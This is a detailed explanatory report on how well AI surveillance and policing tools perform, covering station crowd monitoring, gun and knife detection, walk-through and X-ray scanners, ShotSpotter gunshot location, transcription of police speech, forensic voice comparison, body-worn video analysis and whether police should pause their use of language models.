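In April 2026, the city government reported a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for overcrowded and empty platforms. It didn't say how many cases these rates came from. In October, a Hochbahn manager told a parliamentary committee that some of the zeros related to how long the software recognised a platform as empty and were not percentages. The committee also learned there was no final report on the first phase. Kurz reports that Hochbahn nevertheless plans to watch passengers at another station, Landungsbrücken, from early 2027.

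The software plausibly counts people well because it doesn't have to interpret what they are doing. The stations also had new equipment with three cameras side by side, which Hochbahn found much better than its existing cameras. The results may therefore not apply to stations with older cameras, and they don't show that the software can recognise a fight.

London's transport authority ran a broader trial at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to documents that Wired obtained and reported on in 2024, the software generated more than 44,000 alerts, about 120 a day, and sent 19,000 of them to staff in real time. It flagged children following their parents through the ticket barriers as possible fare dodgers, and it couldn't tell folding bicycles, which passengers may take on trains, from ordinary ones.

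The London developers also lacked examples of violence. Police officers held up a machete and a gun in front of the cameras while the station was closed, to help train the software to detect weapons. For aggression, the trial used raised arms as a substitute. Raised arms are easy to detect, but people also raise their arms to wave or stretch, and an attacker may not raise them at all.

France held the largest of these trials, for the 2024 Paris Olympics. A May 2023 law allowed police and transport operators to use AI to look for eight kinds of event. These included dense crowds, abandoned objects, people who had fallen, intrusions and weapons, but not fights. An independent evaluation committee reported in early 2025 that performance varied widely with the type of event, the operator and the position of the cameras.

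Detecting intrusion into a closed area was among the more successful uses, because an operator can mark the area on the picture and the software only has to detect a person entering it. Estimates of crowd density were less consistent, because people in a packed crowd hide one another. The software was bad at detecting people who had fallen and abandoned objects. At the national railway company, SNCF, 62% of 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false. The software had misidentified objects such as benches, signs and cleaning equipment as luggage. Many of the remaining alerts were technically correct but of no interest to staff, and only 21 of the 270 were useful.

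The trial was due to end in March 2025. The Constitutional Council struck down a first extension on procedural grounds, but a later law on the 2030 Winter Olympics extended the trial to the end of 2027.

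## How well do weapon detectors work on new cameras and scanners?

Gun detectors trained on staged footage performed very poorly on recordings of real robberies and shootings, and baggage X-ray software can lose accuracy when the scanner changes. This happens even though guns and knives should be easier to detect than fights, because software can look for their shape without interpreting what anyone is doing. For the products that schools and transport operators have bought, the published figures mostly cover false alarms and rarely missed weapons.

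### Why guns are hard to detect on camera

Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and records images 1,920 pixels wide. At a distance of five metres, the image covers a width of ten metres, so a 20-centimetre handgun is about 38 pixels long. At 20 metres, the gun is about ten pixels long, and many detectors shrink the image further to save computing time. The hand usually covers the grip, leaving a short dark bar that could be a phone or a torch.

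Most photographs of guns on the web look very different from surveillance footage. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) reports that most public handgun datasets show the weapon in profile, filling the image, against a plain background. Other datasets come from gun catalogues, advertisements and films, where the lighting is good and the gun is deliberately made easy to see. A detector trained on such images can rely on details, such as the trigger guard, that are no longer visible when the gun spans only ten pixels.

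Staged footage from real surveillance cameras, like that used in the London Underground trial, solves the problem of viewpoint but may still not be realistic enough. *CCTV-Gun* (Yellapragada, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared two staged datasets, Monash and USRT, with 1,616 frames from 74 videos of real robberies and shootings in the UCF-Crime dataset. The real frames were only 320 by 240 pixels, and handguns in them averaged 16 pixels in size, compared with 25 in Monash and 47 in USRT.

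Researchers trained five detectors on each of three datasets, then trained them again on pairs of datasets and tested them on the third. They scored the detectors by average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector, and counted a detection as correct if the box the software drew overlapped the true one enough.

| Test images | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
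| Monash (staged) | 87–92% | 48–61% |
| USRT (staged) | 37–49% | 16–27% |
| UCF-Crime (real) | 43–57% | 4–12% |

All the detectors did worse on a new dataset, and they did worst on images of real crimes. On those images, their scores for detecting people also fell, from 87–90% to 16–64%. Poor image quality therefore probably explains much of the loss, along with the way real robbers hold guns.

Training on staged footage first did not improve detectors' performance on real footage. Yellapragada and colleagues trained five detectors on the two staged datasets and then on the real footage. Four scored lower than versions that had started from a general dataset of everyday objects, and the fifth scored the same.

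The comparison may exaggerate the loss for a new installation, because current cameras record far more detail than 320 by 240 pixels. The scores for training on real footage may also be too high. The researchers took two frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test would have been easier if frames from the same video were used for both training and testing.

These detectors are also several years old, but free alternatives still seem weak. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that no public model was robust enough for general weapon detection in surveillance, so the developers trained their own. They included images of people holding smartphones, wallets, cards and banknotes, and penalised the detector during training whenever it classified one of these objects as a weapon. This should reduce false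 alerts for those four objects, but not necessarily for the many others people carry.

### The gun that the cameras missed in Nashville

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a fellow student in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, then killed himself. The school's gun detection software, made by Omnilert, raised no alert for his pistol.

According to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, when the software detects a visible gun, it normally sends a picture, a short video and the camera's location to a person, who decides whether the threat is real. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that detection takes less than a second and that an emergency response usually starts within 20 seconds.

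At Antioch, the software flagged nothing for the reviewers to check. A spokesperson for the school district said that the gunman was too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert, however, told WPLN News that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of those cameras in the cafeteria was pointing at another part of the room. The company also understood that the gunman had kept the pistol hidden until the shooting.

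If the pistol was in view but too small, a sharper camera or a better detector might have found it. If the camera was pointing elsewhere, changing the software would not have helped, and the important mistake was the choice of which cameras to connect. Neither the district nor Omnilert is neutral, since the district chose the cameras and a student wounded in the shooting is suing Omnilert.

Omnilert says its software was working, citing alerts it later raised for police officers' drawn guns, including on the cafeteria camera. Those alerts show that the software was running and could detect some guns there, but not how often it would detect a pistol drawn in a crowded cafeteria.

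Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union raised a more basic problem, which is that attackers often hide a gun until just before they use it. Even a perfect detector would then leave almost no time to respond. His claim that these systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting is too strong, because some attackers walk in with the weapon visible. But tests on images of visible guns don't measure how often a gun will come into view early enough for people to respond.

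### The snack packet in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's weapon detection software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School near Baltimore. Allen had been eating crisps after football practice. Police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found an empty crisp packet.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

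- **7:04 pm:** Omnilert sent the alert to the school system for review.
- **7:05–7:06 pm:** two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed and cancelled it.
- **7:17 pm:** the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- **7:23 pm:** the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

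The technical error was a false positive, but its cause is disputed. Omnilert told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the packet. In the image, he was holding an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Both explanations are plausible, since a detector trained on images of partly hidden guns might rely heavily on the hand.

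Omnilert's reviewers had looked at the image and confirmed it as a possible gun before forwarding it. The school system's reviewers correctly dismissed the alert within two minutes. But the principal, who had also received the original alert, didn't notice the cancellation and reported the threat 11 minutes after others had dismissed it. According to the inspector general's report, described by The Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the video from a text message and enlarged the image, which could make a user overlook the later message.

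The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program "did what it was supposed to do" because it had sent an alert for people to check. The software did do that, but the system's design also included how alerts were delivered. Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year.

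Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its head of school safety reported no false positives, but also described contacting parents when the system flagged children with toy weapons. He apparently counted those alerts as correct. A district that wanted to detect only real guns would count them as errors, so two districts' false positive rates may not be comparable.

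Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts from its gun-detection software since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The system covers at least 7,000 cameras, so 7,000 alerts would average no more than one per camera. As with live face recognition, false alerts can be rare on any one camera even when most alerts need no police response. The figures don't show how many visible guns the software missed.

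The inspector general also found no evidence of racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and doesn't use race. This doesn't rule out bias, because such software can still make more errors for some groups, for example if dark objects are harder to identify against dark skin. A comparison of false alerts by group, adjusted for how often each group appears on camera, would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white, which a test of the software couldn't answer.

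### Walk-through scanners

After the shooting at Antioch, Nashville's school district connected more cameras to Omnilert and installed walk-through scanners made by Evolv. The scanners can detect a gun under a jacket, which an ordinary camera can't. Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry.

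New York police tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans and 118 false positives, a rate of 4.3%. Officers recovered 12 knives and no guns, according to CBS News. If the scanners detected all 12 knives, about 9% of their alerts were correct. At a 4.3% false positive rate, a station that scanned 10,000 passengers a day would have more than 400 false alerts daily.

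Finding no guns is almost no evidence about whether the scanners can detect them. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be only about a one-in-four chance that any of the 2,749 people scanned had one. The police could have measured misses by sending officers through with known weapons, much as face recognition testers use volunteers. They also didn't disclose how long each scan took, how many officers it needed or how many passengers refused.

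Weapon detection may be harder in schools than in subway stations. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. According to the FTC, the scanners missed weapons in several schools and flagged laptops, binders and water bottles.

In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would have about 500 false alarms each morning, and staff would lose most of the time the scanners were meant to save.

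In its complaint, the FTC also challenged a report that Evolv had promoted as independent evidence. According to Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who supported the case, the complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings. If this is true, a buyer couldn't rely on the report, even though it described a test in a real setting.

Evolv settled the case under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which bars it from misrepresenting what its scanners can detect, how often they raise false alarms or how they performed in tests. It also had to let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv later told The Baltimore Sun that the FTC had not challenged "the core efficacy" of its products. It said that more than 1,300 schools used them and that they had stopped students from bringing in guns.

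The company is right that the legal case was about its advertising, but the FTC's complaint also alleged that, at average settings, the scanners failed to detect guns and knives reliably. No court tested that allegation because the case ended in a settlement. Examples of guns that the scanners found don't show how reliable the scanners are, because those examples leave out the guns that got through.

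### How an X-ray image depends on the scanner

Baggage scanners measure how much of an X-ray beam gets through a bag. For a beam of a single energy, the intensity that reaches the detector is

I = I₀ × e^−(μ₁t₁ + μ₂t₂ + …)

Here I₀ is the original intensity, t is the thickness of each object in the beam's path, and μ is how strongly the object's material absorbs X-rays. The value of μ also depends on the beam's energy, so a scanner with different energy settings produces a different image of the same bag.

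Most security scanners compare X-ray readings at two energies to estimate what each object is made of. Software then uses a table to convert the estimates into false colours. Cani, Diou and colleagues note in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) that colour, depth and texture vary with the scanner's specifications and wear. A detector that has learned to recognise a knife partly by its shade of blue may therefore have trouble with images from another scanner model, or from the same machine after years of use.

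How a bag is packed affects detection because the absorption of overlapping objects adds up, as the formula shows. The outline of a knife under a laptop merges with the laptop's parts. Cani and colleagues tested ten detectors on six public datasets and found that deliberate hiding was a bigger problem than ordinary overlap. They measured mean average precision, which is the average precision for each type of object, averaged across all types. One common detector, YOLOv8, scored 91% on images with a single prohibited item and 80% on images in which someone had hidden the item on purpose. On another dataset, its score fell only from 88% to 85% between the least and most heavily covered items.

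Cani and colleagues trained each detector on images from one scanner and tested it on images from another. They used a dataset called EDS, for which researchers had packed bags with everyday objects, including knives, scissors and bottles, and scanned them on three machines. The table shows the results for Co-DETR, the detector that did best.

| | Tested on scanner 1 | Tested on scanner 2 | Tested on scanner 3 |
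|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on scanner 1 | – | 56% | 68% |
| Trained on scanner 2 | 57% | – | 70% |
| Trained on scanner 3 | 69% | 70% | – |

When detectors were trained on one scanner and tested on another, the average was 65%, and YOLOv8 averaged 55%. Without results for training and testing on the same machine, these figures don't show how much accuracy the detectors lost. On images from scanner 2, the same detector scored 14 percentage points higher after training on scanner 3 than after training on scanner 1, so an airport can't assume that software will transfer equally well from every machine.

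*OneFocus* (2026) includes a more direct measure of the loss. An existing model, STING-BEE, scored 46.5% at locating objects in a dataset called STCray after training on other images from that dataset, but only 38.8% after training on a different X-ray collection. The new OneFocus model scored 43.1% after training on that same different collection, so a better model recovered about half of the loss. The datasets differ in their bags and objects as well as their scanners, so the change of scanner may not have caused the whole loss.

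When a test dataset contains different objects from the training data, a drop in a detector's score can easily look like a failure to transfer to new scanners. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on SIXray, a dataset from subway stations, and tested it, without further training, on OPIXray, which contains mainly knives. The share of prohibited items it found fell from 94% to 84%. Its score fell from 80% to 42% on a strict version of mean average precision, which requires the software to mark an object's position very accurately.

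The second fall, in Hossain and colleagues' test, was large, but most of it probably had little to do with a new scanner. When Cani and colleagues trained and tested YOLOv8 on each dataset separately, it scored 79% by the strict measure on SIXray and only 41% on OPIXray. OPIXray is therefore much harder by this measure, even for a detector trained on it.

None of these scores is enough to predict how many bags staff would have to open. Every image in OPIXray contains a prohibited item, but fewer than 1% of the million images in the original SIXray collection do. A security operator would also need the false alarm rate on ordinary luggage at the threshold it planned to use.

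### Identifying seized knives

British police also use AI after they find a weapon. Officers photograph a seized knife and upload the picture to KnifeHunter, which searches a catalogue for the same product. A match can help them trace the retailer and study which knives are common in crime.

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) describe the system's database of 25,250 images of 543 kinds of knife. Much of it is close to operational data. They photographed 332 kinds in a police evidence store, using phones and better cameras and varying the lighting and backgrounds. Another 171 kinds came from a retailer's product photographs and 40 from UK Border Force seizures.

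The researchers tested the system with 443 medium queries, which had moderate changes of angle, lighting and background, and 150 hard ones, in which the knife might be upside down, mostly covered or in extreme light. Many of the hard queries came from real investigations. To make the search more realistic, the researchers added about 125,000 distractors, which are images that matched none of the queries. Some showed other knives from nine police forces, and the rest came from a general image collection.

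| | Without distractors | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Medium queries | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Hard queries | 65.3% | 63.4% |

The scores are again mean average precision, but here the average is across searches. A search scores highly when images of the right knife appear near the top of the list. If the database held two images of the right knife and the system ranked them first and fourth, the precision would be 100% at the first and 50% at the fourth, and the search would score the average of the two, 75%. A score of 63.4% therefore doesn't mean that the top result was right 63.4% of the time.

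Difficult query photographs reduced the system's performance by more than 20 percentage points, while adding distractors to the database reduced it by two points or less. An officer could avoid some of the loss from difficult photographs by laying the knife flat in good light and taking another picture, which isn't possible with a face on a street camera.

Police forces across the UK have used KnifeHunter, including in two rounds of a national knife-crime campaign, but nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. The tests also didn't cover knives that aren't in the catalogue. Police must come across such knives in practice, and the system could then return a similar product with the wrong details, including whether the knife might be an offensive weapon under British law. Mustafa and Husain want an analyst to confirm each match.

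That check should be more reliable than comparing two photographs of faces, because the analyst can hold the knife and look at its markings. It also provides ground truth with little extra work. If analysts recorded whether each top match was right and whether the knife was in the catalogue, the police could work out field accuracy from their ordinary casework.

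## What happens with gunshots, speech, body-worn video and language models?

Microphones can locate most test gunfire to within 15 metres, but when police respond to gunshot alerts, they usually find no evidence that anyone fired a gun. Many of the unexplained alerts could be real shots or fireworks, and nobody knows the proportions. There have been only a few small tests on police material for speech, body-worn video and language models. The errors these tests reveal are easy to overlook because they appear as ordinary sentences in a transcript or report.

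### Locating a gunshot from its sound

ShotSpotter, which more than 100 American cities were using by 2021, listens for gunfire with networks of outdoor microphones. A bang reaches the nearest microphone first. If x is the unknown position of the shot, t₀ the unknown time, sᵢ the position of a microphone, tᵢ the time the sound arrives there and c the speed of sound (about 343 metres per second), then

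|x − sᵢ| = c(tᵢ − t₀)

Subtracting the equation for one microphone from the equation for another removes t₀:

|x − s₁| − |x − s₂| = c(t₁ − t₂)

If the sound reaches microphone 1 half a second after it reaches microphone 2, the shot was about 172 metres closer to microphone 2. The points that fit this difference form a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the shot should be where the two cross. More microphones help to correct timing errors, which occur when a building makes the sound take a longer path. A detour of 17 metres delays the sound by about a twentieth of a second.

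*Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) analysed live gunfire in Pittsburgh. It used random subsets of the microphones that had picked up each shot, and found that six or more microphones could locate 96% of shots to within 15 metres. All the researchers worked for ShotSpotter, but the method is well established and the result is plausible.

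This test had excellent ground truth because the testers knew where each gun was. But every sound they analysed was a gunshot, so the result can't show how often the system mistakes fireworks for gunfire. The test also doesn't cover shots picked up by fewer than six microphones.

### What police find after an alert

ShotSpotter's software flags possible gunshots, and an employee listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police. The review is supposed to take less than a minute, and reviewers dismiss most of the sounds.

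The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, from 2024, sampled eight months and found that police confirmed a shooting after 8–20% of alerts. In June 2023 the results were:

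| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

An unconfirmed alert may still have come from real gunfire. Officers may find no evidence because the person who fired left before they arrived, the gun was a revolver, which doesn't eject cartridge cases, or the bullet landed far away. The share of that month's alerts that were correct was between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts came from real gunfire, and 95%, if all of them did. The police department argued that later evidence may confirm more shootings, but it doesn't collect the data needed to check.

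ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, claims much better performance. ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Responding Unconfirmed Gunshots* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the system's detections had been 97% accurate over four years across all its police customers, and that the firm Edgeworth Analytics had verified this. If this means that 97% of alerts were correct, it fits the audits only if nearly all unconfirmed alerts came from gunfire. Even then, accuracy in New York that month would be slightly below 97%, because 5% of alerts there were unfounded.

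Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024), in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*, replied on SoundThinking's behalf by citing a 50% rise in shootings in one week of June 2024. A rise in shootings makes a working detector more valuable, but it isn't evidence that ShotSpotter works.

### A contract that rewards false alerts

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire and locate it to within 25 metres. The police calculated performance as

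alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds)

This formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not police confirm a shooting, but it counts a miss only when police learn of a shooting some other way. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five wrongly dismissed ones, which gave a score of 78%. If the company had sent 165 more alerts, all set off by fireworks, its score would have risen to 90%.

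Counting only confirmed shootings would give a much lower figure. If police confirmed 20% of those 105 alerts, the highest rate in the months the auditors sampled, the system detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30, a detection rate of 41%. This estimate is probably too low, because police are more likely to learn of a missed shooting if it leaves victims or witnesses. Even so, the official score depends heavily on treating unconfirmed alerts as correct.

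Performance also varied by place. ShotSpotter missed its target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022, but generally met it in the other boroughs in 2022. The company blamed noise, construction and dense buildings in Harlem, and moved or replaced some sensors. By early 2023, its official score was above 90% in all five boroughs. The New York City Comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract, objecting in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract had no penalty for false alerts.

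An evaluation in Durham, North Carolina, provides better evidence about misses because it started from known casualties. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* counted 52 incidents in the pilot area in which someone was wounded or killed. ShotSpotter raised an alert for 26 of them, while emergency calls reported 50. Human or system error caused eight of the 26 misses. ShotSpotter is designed only for outdoor gunfire, and if the other 18 misses were all outside its intended scope, it detected 26 of 34 incidents, or 76%.

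### Faster responses and their value

Supporters argue that gunshot sensors report shootings that residents don't. The Chicago inspector general cites research that found only 12.4% of gunfire incidents in Washington, DC, led to an emergency call. But that research used ShotSpotter's own data to count the incidents. If some of them were fireworks, residents reported more than 12.4% of the real shootings.

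The evidence that sensors save time is stronger. In New York, police reached ShotSpotter alerts in an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for emergency calls about outdoor gunfire. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* reports faster responses in Chicago and Kansas City too, but no gain in public safety. The extra alerts also take time to check. In June 2023, New York officers spent about 427 hours on alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting, assuming only one officer responded to each.

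Recent decisions still rely on limited evidence. In December 2026, Phoenix agreed to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival to ShotSpotter. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports that an internal police evaluation found response times had fallen from 18 minutes to 12 in the areas covered. Two research reviews from 2026 found that gunshot detection did not consistently reduce crime, though they mostly covered ShotSpotter.

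Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter more than two years ago. In May 2026, a University of Chicago project reported that emergency response times had improved by 4.2 minutes in areas that used to have the sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the project made a simple before-and-after comparison. The crime figures from Croydon's face recognition trial have the same weakness.

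CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is revising plans to test gunshot detection again. The city could learn a lot by firing blanks and setting off fireworks without telling the system's reviewers when. Testers would know what made each of these sounds, and the test would still include the street's real noise and echoes.

### Transcribing police speech

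The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + omitted words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

On LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of people reading books aloud, the best speech recognition systems have word error rates of about 2%. On 27 British body-worn recordings, Mustafa and Husain found rates between 5.7% and 13.7%. A ten-minute conversation contains about 1,500 words, so those rates would produce roughly 85 to 205 errors, compared with 30 at the benchmark rate.

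The error rates for body-worn video may be too low. The researchers used Whisper, a speech recognition program, to draft the reference transcripts before people corrected them, so some of its errors may remain. They also excluded speech that nobody could understand. The rates also don't show which errors matter, because omitting "not" from "he did not have a knife" counts the same as omitting "um".

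Police radio is hard to transcribe because it has a narrow frequency range and static, and the beginnings of transmissions are clipped. Officers also use codes, call signs and street names that rarely appear in training data. Speech recognition systems use the surrounding words to resolve unclear sounds, so they may replace an unfamiliar code with a common phrase. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues transcribed about 46 hours of police radio and found that standard systems performed poorly. After further training on the radio recordings, the systems came close to the accuracy of human transcribers, who also found the task difficult.

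Accent and dialect also affect how accurately systems transcribe speech. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Newer systems are more accurate overall, but the gap may not have closed. Mustafa and Husain didn't label speakers' ethnicity or accent, so their test can't measure such differences.

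Background speech causes a different kind of error. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an incident in Utah in which an officer's camera picked up a film playing in the background. An AI system reportedly used the recording to draft a police report saying the officer had turned into a frog. Anyone would notice this error, but a threat spoken by a film character could be mistaken for real evidence.

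### Comparing voices for a court

In forensic voice comparison, an expert assesses whether the speaker in one recording, such as a ransom call, is the known speaker in another. Many experts report a likelihood ratio:

LR = probability of the evidence if the speakers are the same ÷ probability of the evidence if they are different

To validate a system, testers run it on pairs of recordings whose speakers they know. They often summarise the results with the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

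C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-speaker pairs]

A perfect system scores 0, and a system that always gives a ratio of 1, which provides no information, scores 1. Confident mistakes carry a large penalty. For example, a ratio of 1,000 for two different speakers adds about 10 to the sum that is divided by the number of pairs to give the second average.

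The test recordings should match the conditions of the case, as a consensus statement that Morrison and colleagues published in 2021 recommends. If the case involves a noisy phone call and a police interview, testers should pair similar calls with similar interviews, using speakers of the same sex and language. In 2016, Morrison and Enzinger gave several laboratories recordings based on a real case, in which the unknown speaker had phoned a call centre and police had interviewed the suspect in an echoing room.

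An invented example shows how a mismatch affects error rates. Suppose that on clear recordings, similarity scores average 4 for the same speaker and 0 for different speakers, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 then misses 2.3% of same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts 2.3% of different-speaker pairs. The table shows the effect of noise that lowers the same-speaker average to 2.

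| Recordings | Threshold | Same-speaker pairs missed | Different-speaker pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Noisy | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Noisy | 1 | 16% | 16% |

As with blurred faces, lowering the threshold can't restore the lost information. The likelihood ratio can even support the wrong conclusion. With calibration on clear recordings, a score of 1.5 is about seven times as probable if the speakers are different, but with calibration on the noisy ones, it is almost three times as probable if they are the same. Other mismatches could falsely incriminate someone, for example if the system treats the sound of a shared phone line as a similarity between voices.

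Researchers can rarely get real intercepted calls. ROXANNE, an EU-funded project that developed speech and network analysis tools for investigating organised crime, therefore had volunteers act out calls in several languages between members of an invented criminal network. The researchers knew who was speaking, so they could test whether software linked the right calls. But volunteers have less reason than real suspects to whisper, use private slang or disguise their voices, so good results on these calls may not carry over to real ones.

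### Finding events in body-worn video

Police record far more body-worn video than anyone can review. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours, and prosecutors often could not watch the footage. Most AI tools for this footage analyse only the sound. Mustafa and Husain, who also developed KnifeHunter, tested whether newer systems could also analyse the images.

Mustafa and Husain's dataset, UKBWV-27, contains 118 minutes of public footage from 16 British forces. The systems had to transcribe the speech, label each speaker as an officer, a member of the public or someone else, and find 16 kinds of event, such as handcuffing, searches and Taser use. Their own pipeline uses one model for the video and another for the sound, and GPT-5 then organises the results. They compared it with three general models that process video and sound together.

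| | Word error rate | Speaker errors | Event F1 | Unsupported events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's pipeline | 5.7% | 27.7% | 63.1 | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 60.6 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 52.0 | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 49.7 | 29.5% |

F1 combines precision with the share of real events a system finds. A system would score 63 if, for example, 63% of its reported events were correct and it found 63% of the real ones. A reported event counted as correct if it had the right label and its interval overlapped the true one by at least 30% of the total period the two covered. A search reported from second 10 to second 20 would pass if the search really lasted from second 15 to second 25.

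An unsupported event is one that a viewer can't confirm from the recording. The category includes duplicates and partly correct events as well as inventions, so the best pipeline may have invented fewer than 13.6% of its events. Another AI model judged which events were unsupported, and it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 events. But it accepted one of the 25 events that the reviewers had rejected, and with so few examples, its true rate of such mistakes could be almost one in five.

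The speaker errors include speech that a system failed to transcribe at the right time, as well as speech it assigned to the wrong role. But the measure is lenient when two speakers share a role. A system that attributed one suspect's threat to another suspect would still get the role right, because both are members of the public. A transcript for a criminal case would need to distinguish them.

All four systems did worse on recordings that were long, noisy or edited. The best pipeline's F1 was 68.3 on recordings shorter than two minutes and 53.0 on those longer than five. It scored 49.7 on three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where the weakest system scored 37.8. Scores were 9 to 12 points lower on recordings that publishers had released with logos or captions, even after the researchers removed the affected parts. These groups of recordings are small and overlap, so the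 test can't separate the effects of noise, length and editing.

The sample isn't representative of police footage. News outlets, which favour serious or controversial incidents over routine conversations, published 24 of the 27 recordings. Publishers may also have chosen the clearest excerpts. Some models' training data may have included the recordings or news reports about them, which would make the test easier. Two AI models drafted the list of true events before people corrected it, so the list may omit events that AI systems tend to miss.

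Even so, the results suggest that these systems could help supervisors check searches. The best pipeline processed a minute of video in 37 seconds and gave a time for each event, so a supervisor could go directly to any search it reported. This would help much less with searches that the system missed. No police force has tested the pipeline, and Mustafa and Husain didn't measure how long people would take to check its output.

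### Should police pause their use of language models?

Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that police should stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can attempt almost any task a user describes in words.

They argue that developers can measure the errors of narrower systems, such as face recognition, because they have to define and label correct answers for training. A police force can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt, without doing any of this work. A witness statement can be summarised correctly in many ways, and a misleading summary may contain only true sentences. Bias is also harder to measure when it appears in wording, for example if a model describes the same behaviour as "aggressive" in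 one person and "distressed" in another.

Relins and Birks also doubt that human review solves the problem. To find an error in a summary, a reviewer may have to read all the original material, in which case the summary saves no time. A model's explanation of its answer doesn't help much, because it can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached the answer. Relins and Birks propose an independent regulator that would decide when the evidence is good enough to end the pause and would require new tests when a model changes.

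They accept that the tools could reduce paperwork and improve the detection of patterns in large collections of records. Their main argument for waiting is that a tool is hard to withdraw once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings.

Checking an answer can be much faster than finding it, as when a model points to the moment in an hour of video when police carry out a search, so the case against human review is too broad. It is stronger for summaries, because a reviewer who reads only the summary can't see what it leaves out. A complete pause could stop useful work where errors are easy to check, though police could still run trials on closed cases.

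Supporters of adoption point to the time officers spend writing. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Vendors claim that AI can cut this time by 80–90%, but the most rigorous study so far found no reduction. The federation wants the US Department of Justice to fund independent tests so that local forces can decide whether and how to use these tools, but it doesn't call for a pause.

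AI errors have already appeared in real police reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, described an otherwise excellent report in which AI had included an officer who wasn't at the scene. The mistake may not have affected the facts of the alleged crime, but an officer who swears that such a report is accurate gives defence lawyers a reason to question the officer's reliability in later cases.

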